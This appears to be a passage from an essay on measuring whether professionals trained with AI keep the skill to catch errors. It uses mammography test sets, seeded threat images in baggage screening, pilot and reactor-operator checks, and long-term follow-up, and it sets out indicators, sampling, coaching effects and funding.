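PERFORMS would need some changes before it could test the claim. The organisers discourage trainees from taking part because the cases are too hard for them. They offer a separate scheme, IMPROVE, to people training for some of the roles. They could give trainees retired PERFORMS cases at fixed points in their training. They would also have to repeat some old cases in new sets, so that a fall in scores doesn't just reflect harder cases, and record when each reader started and when the reader's unit began using AI. Research access is possible in principle, because Michalopoulou, Darker and colleagues used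 PERFORMS with readers in an international randomised study (*Breast imaging readers' performance in the PERFORMS test-set based assessment scheme*, 2025).

Test scores predict real performance, but not strongly. Among 452 readers in England, the correlation between cancers found in the tests and in actual screening was only 0.18, partly because the real figures are noisy. *Breast screening*, the British government's guidance for readers, requires them to be the first reader of at least 1,500 cases a year, which contain only about a dozen cancers. A single PERFORMS set contains more than twice as many. Still, a small difference in test scores between cohorts would be weak evidence of a difference in care.

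The scheme has also tried correcting a wrongly set criterion. British readers were recalling too many healthy women, so in October 2021 the organisers offered an optional set focused on features that don't need a recall. *Symposium Mammographicum 2023* (2023) reports that the recall rate was significantly lower afterwards. A similar set with the opposite aim might help cohort B.

### False images in baggage screening

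Unlike PERFORMS readers, airport security staff often don't know when they are being tested, because their X-ray machines insert pictures of guns, knives and bombs into images of real luggage. Under European Commission (2015) rules, the machine must give no sign that an image is false until the screener has responded or failed to respond. It then displays a message and records the result under the screener's name.

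A cohort test could use these records, since a screener's hit rate is the share of seeded errors she catches. The rules only require machines to be able to store individual results for at least 12 months, so airports would have to keep the results for many years and add each screener's hire date and the detection software she trained with. They would also need to record each screener's false alarms for researchers to calculate d′. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* also describes baggage decisions in terms of hits and false alarms.

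Airports have also had problems with seeded errors. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had 51 screeners at a European airport rate a sample of 600 false images. About a third looked wrong, for example because a gun seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe or lay where no terrorist would hide it. This was much more common when the machine projected the object onto loose items in a tray (65%) than onto a packed bag (8%). Staff at this airport caught 88% of false images, but they may have learned to look for fakes instead of weapons.

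Errors planted in contracts or code could have the same fault. A researcher can reduce the risk by using mistakes that AI systems or people really made, and by asking experts beforehand to guess which errors are planted. If they guess well, the test partly measures the ability to recognize planted errors.

Planting errors in live work also solves a problem with the 200-output test, in which a fifth of the work is faulty. People flag errors less readily when errors are rare, so they would probably miss a larger share in a real job where one contract in a hundred is wrong. A software company could slip a few faulty changes into its normal review queue each month, provided that it blocks them from going live. A hospital would have to be more careful, because a planted scan could cause harm if it displaced a real patient or reached the wrong record.

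### Simulator checks and licensing examinations

Airlines already test pilots regularly. To fly for an American airline, a captain must have passed a proficiency check in the previous 12 months and, in the previous six, either a check or an approved simulator course, according to LegalFix's copy of the federal rule, *§ 121.441*. Airlines can also join a voluntary programme, described in the FAA's *Advanced Qualification Program* (2006), that replaces fixed training hours with training and evaluation based on proficiency. The programme includes collecting data on the proficiency of individuals and crews, according to the FAA's *Advanced Qualification Program (AQP)*.

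For a cohort test, airlines would have to keep a few pilot exercises the same for decades, including one in which an instrument fails without warning. They would also have to release each pilot's graded score from the first attempt, with names removed. A record of passes is much less useful, because a pilot who struggles can train and try again until she passes.

Gan and Gan describe stricter rules for American nuclear reactor operators. To keep an active licence, an operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts every quarter. Anyone who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before resuming. Operators must also pass an operating test every year and practise specified emergencies, on a simulator where necessary. A licensing body for doctors or accountants could similarly require a minimum amount of unaided checking and an annual seeded-error test. The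 reactor rules show that a regulator can require regular practice from people whose automation seldom fails.

Most professions test people only once, when they qualify. A licensing examination without AI would show whether universities still teach the fundamentals, but it comes too early to show what juniors fail to learn at work. Examiners could extend it by inviting people back after five years. They would also need to ask candidates in some questions to find what is wrong with a finished piece of work, and repeat some of these questions every year. They should publish the raw scores, because if they adjust the pass mark so that roughly the same share of candidates passes each time, the pass rate will look steady even if candidates' knowledge changes.

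### Following people and their work over time

A single test can't show whether a skill lasts. In the short trials of learning with AI, the longest delay before a test was about a week. A researcher studying professional training should test people again after six months or a year, using new cases, and record how much they practised in between. One person's score is too imprecise to reveal a gradual decline. Gan and Gan give an example in which the loss between two tests is less than half the standard error of a single score. If everyone declined at the same rate, about 75 people would each have to take the test twice to give the researcher a good chance of detecting the decline.

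Time spent checking is much easier to record, because most review software already logs when someone opens a file and when they approve it. Suppose the median review falls from ten minutes to four after a firm adopts AI. The reviewers may have become careless, or the AI may have made the work easier to follow. Researchers can use the seeded errors to distinguish these explanations, since careless reviewers would catch fewer. They could also give some reviewers ten minutes and others four, to measure how much review time affects the number of errors caught.

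Errors discovered later are the most convincing evidence, but they take the longest to collect. In *Finding the optimal recall rate in breast cancer screening*, 21 Dutch radiologists scored mammograms between March and June 2019. The researchers obtained follow-up data in June 2024, including cancers that had appeared between screening rounds. The 40,829 examinations contained 315 cancers. Law firms and software companies could shorten the wait by having senior staff re-examine a random sample of approved work each year. Complaints alone are a poor substitute because they miss errors that nobody has noticed.

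Surveys of confidence can't replace these tests. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) followed people through three survey rounds and treated changes in their confidence in checking AI as evidence that their competence was eroding. In the last round, their confidence in checking AI on complex problems was 59.1%. But a person may feel less confident either because she has got worse at checking or because she has seen more of AI's mistakes and become a better judge of the risk.

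### Indicators for the five links

The table lists what a profession could measure to test each step of the claim. "Early adopters" are hospitals or firms that gave trainees AI before others did, preferably in an order chosen at random.

| Link | Measure | Data source | How early it would show | Result for the claim | Result against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AI takes over novices' tasks | Share of beginners' tasks that juniors do themselves | Work logs and draft histories | Within months | The share falls and no other practice replaces it | Juniors keep the tasks or do harder ones themselves |
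| 2. Novices learn less | Unaided score at the end of each training year | Shared test cases, examinations | One to three years | Trainees at early adopters fall behind | Their scores keep up |
| 2. Novices learn less | Unaided score 6 to 12 months later | The same people, new cases | Two to four years | The gap lasts or grows | The gap closes as they work |
| 3. Checking needs what they missed | d′ on seeded errors, next to scores on similar problems solved unaided | The central test | One to three years | People who can't solve the problems also miss the errors | d′ holds up although they solve fewer problems |
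| 3. Checking needs what they missed | Share of rare faults caught | A separate part of the central test | One to five years | A large gap on rare faults | No gap on rare faults |
| 3. Checking needs what they missed | Time spent checking | Review software | Within months | Less time and more missed errors | Less time and as many catches |
| 4. Humans still have to check | d′ of people with AI, compared with AI alone | The same cases, scored again for each new AI system | At once | People catch serious faults that the AI misses | People add nothing or make results worse |
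| 4. Humans still have to check | Errors found later | Audits, complaints, patient follow-up | One to five years or more | Serious errors still get past AI review | Few do, even in work no human checked |
| 5. Experts retire before anyone fixes the gap | Scores at ten years' experience, compared with earlier experts' at that stage | Stored test results | About ten years | The gap remains | The gap has closed |
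| 5. Experts retire before anyone fixes the gap | Time needed to retrain people who missed out | Trials of retraining | About a year | Retraining takes years and needs the older experts | A short course is enough |

The indicators that change first are the easiest to misread. A law firm may find within months that its juniors no longer write first drafts, but that doesn't show whether they can spot a missing clause. The measures that would settle the question take years. In the earlier example of a profession that cut hiring, the number of experts didn't fall until ten years later.

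However, one of the slow measures has to start while today's experts are still working, because they must be tested now if people in 2036 are to be compared with them. The retraining trial can also start now. If a three-month course brought weak checkers up to their predecessors' level, link 5 would be doubtful, regardless of what happened to the other links.

### AI systems that change during the study

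AI models will be replaced several times during a five-year study. Researchers should therefore record the exact version of both the AI that people trained with and the AI that helps them in the test, as Taib and colleagues did for the program they tested. A junior who used a chatbot in 2024 was trained differently from one who supervises coding agents in 2026, and grouping both as "trained with AI" could hide a real effect.

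The seeded errors will also become outdated. Mistakes typical of a 2024 model may be rare by 2030, and a cohort that missed them then would have lost little of practical value. A test therefore needs some fixed cases, to show whether people know less than their predecessors did, and some new cases based on current systems' mistakes, to show whether the loss matters in practice. If scores fell on the fixed cases but not on the new ones, people would have lost knowledge they no longer needed.

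### Who takes part

Volunteers are a poor sample because people who expect to do badly can decline, and so can firms that want to hide poor results. Compulsory schemes like PERFORMS largely avoid this problem, but people who find the work too hard may still leave the profession within a few years. Testing only those who remain would then overstate the skill of the original cohort, so researchers should test people early in their careers and record how many leave.

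Changes in who gets hired can also hide a loss of skill. If firms hire fewer juniors, as the payroll data suggest, they can choose stronger applicants. The new cohort might then score as well as the old one even if each person learned less than they would have before. Researchers could use school results or entrance exams from before people were hired to compare those who started out equally able.

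### Coaching for the test

People will practise for the test once its results affect their careers. A junior who studies a hundred seeded errors may become a better checker, and both PERFORMS and the baggage system give feedback so that people learn. But practice and feedback also spoil the measurement, because a cohort that has practised more will score higher even if its ordinary training was worse.

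The simplest way to keep people from just learning to recognise the seeded errors is to keep some test cases secret and give no feedback on them. Researchers can also check whether errors found later in real work decline when coaching raises test scores. If they do, people have learned something useful rather than only how to spot seeded errors.

### Who would pay

The test would be fairly inexpensive, at about $220,000. Two cohorts of 48 people, with each person checking the same 200 outputs for five minutes apiece, would need 1,600 hours, or $160,000 at $100 an hour. Having three experts each spend an hour verifying every output would add $60,000. A profession with 50,000 members could cover the total with a one-time charge of less than $5 per member. Following several hospitals for years would cost far more, mostly because someone would have to coordinate them.

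A single firm has little reason to pay even the smaller sum. The results would help its competitors as much as itself, and a bad result could upset clients or be used in a lawsuit. AI companies have the money but also a stake in the result, so they would have to let others design the test and publish the findings. Licensing bodies and professional negligence insurers seem better placed to fund the tests, since both lose if missed errors become more common. British mammography readers must take their tests, and many countries require airports to insert false images. So other professions will probably not test their checkers regularly until a regulator or an insurer requires it.
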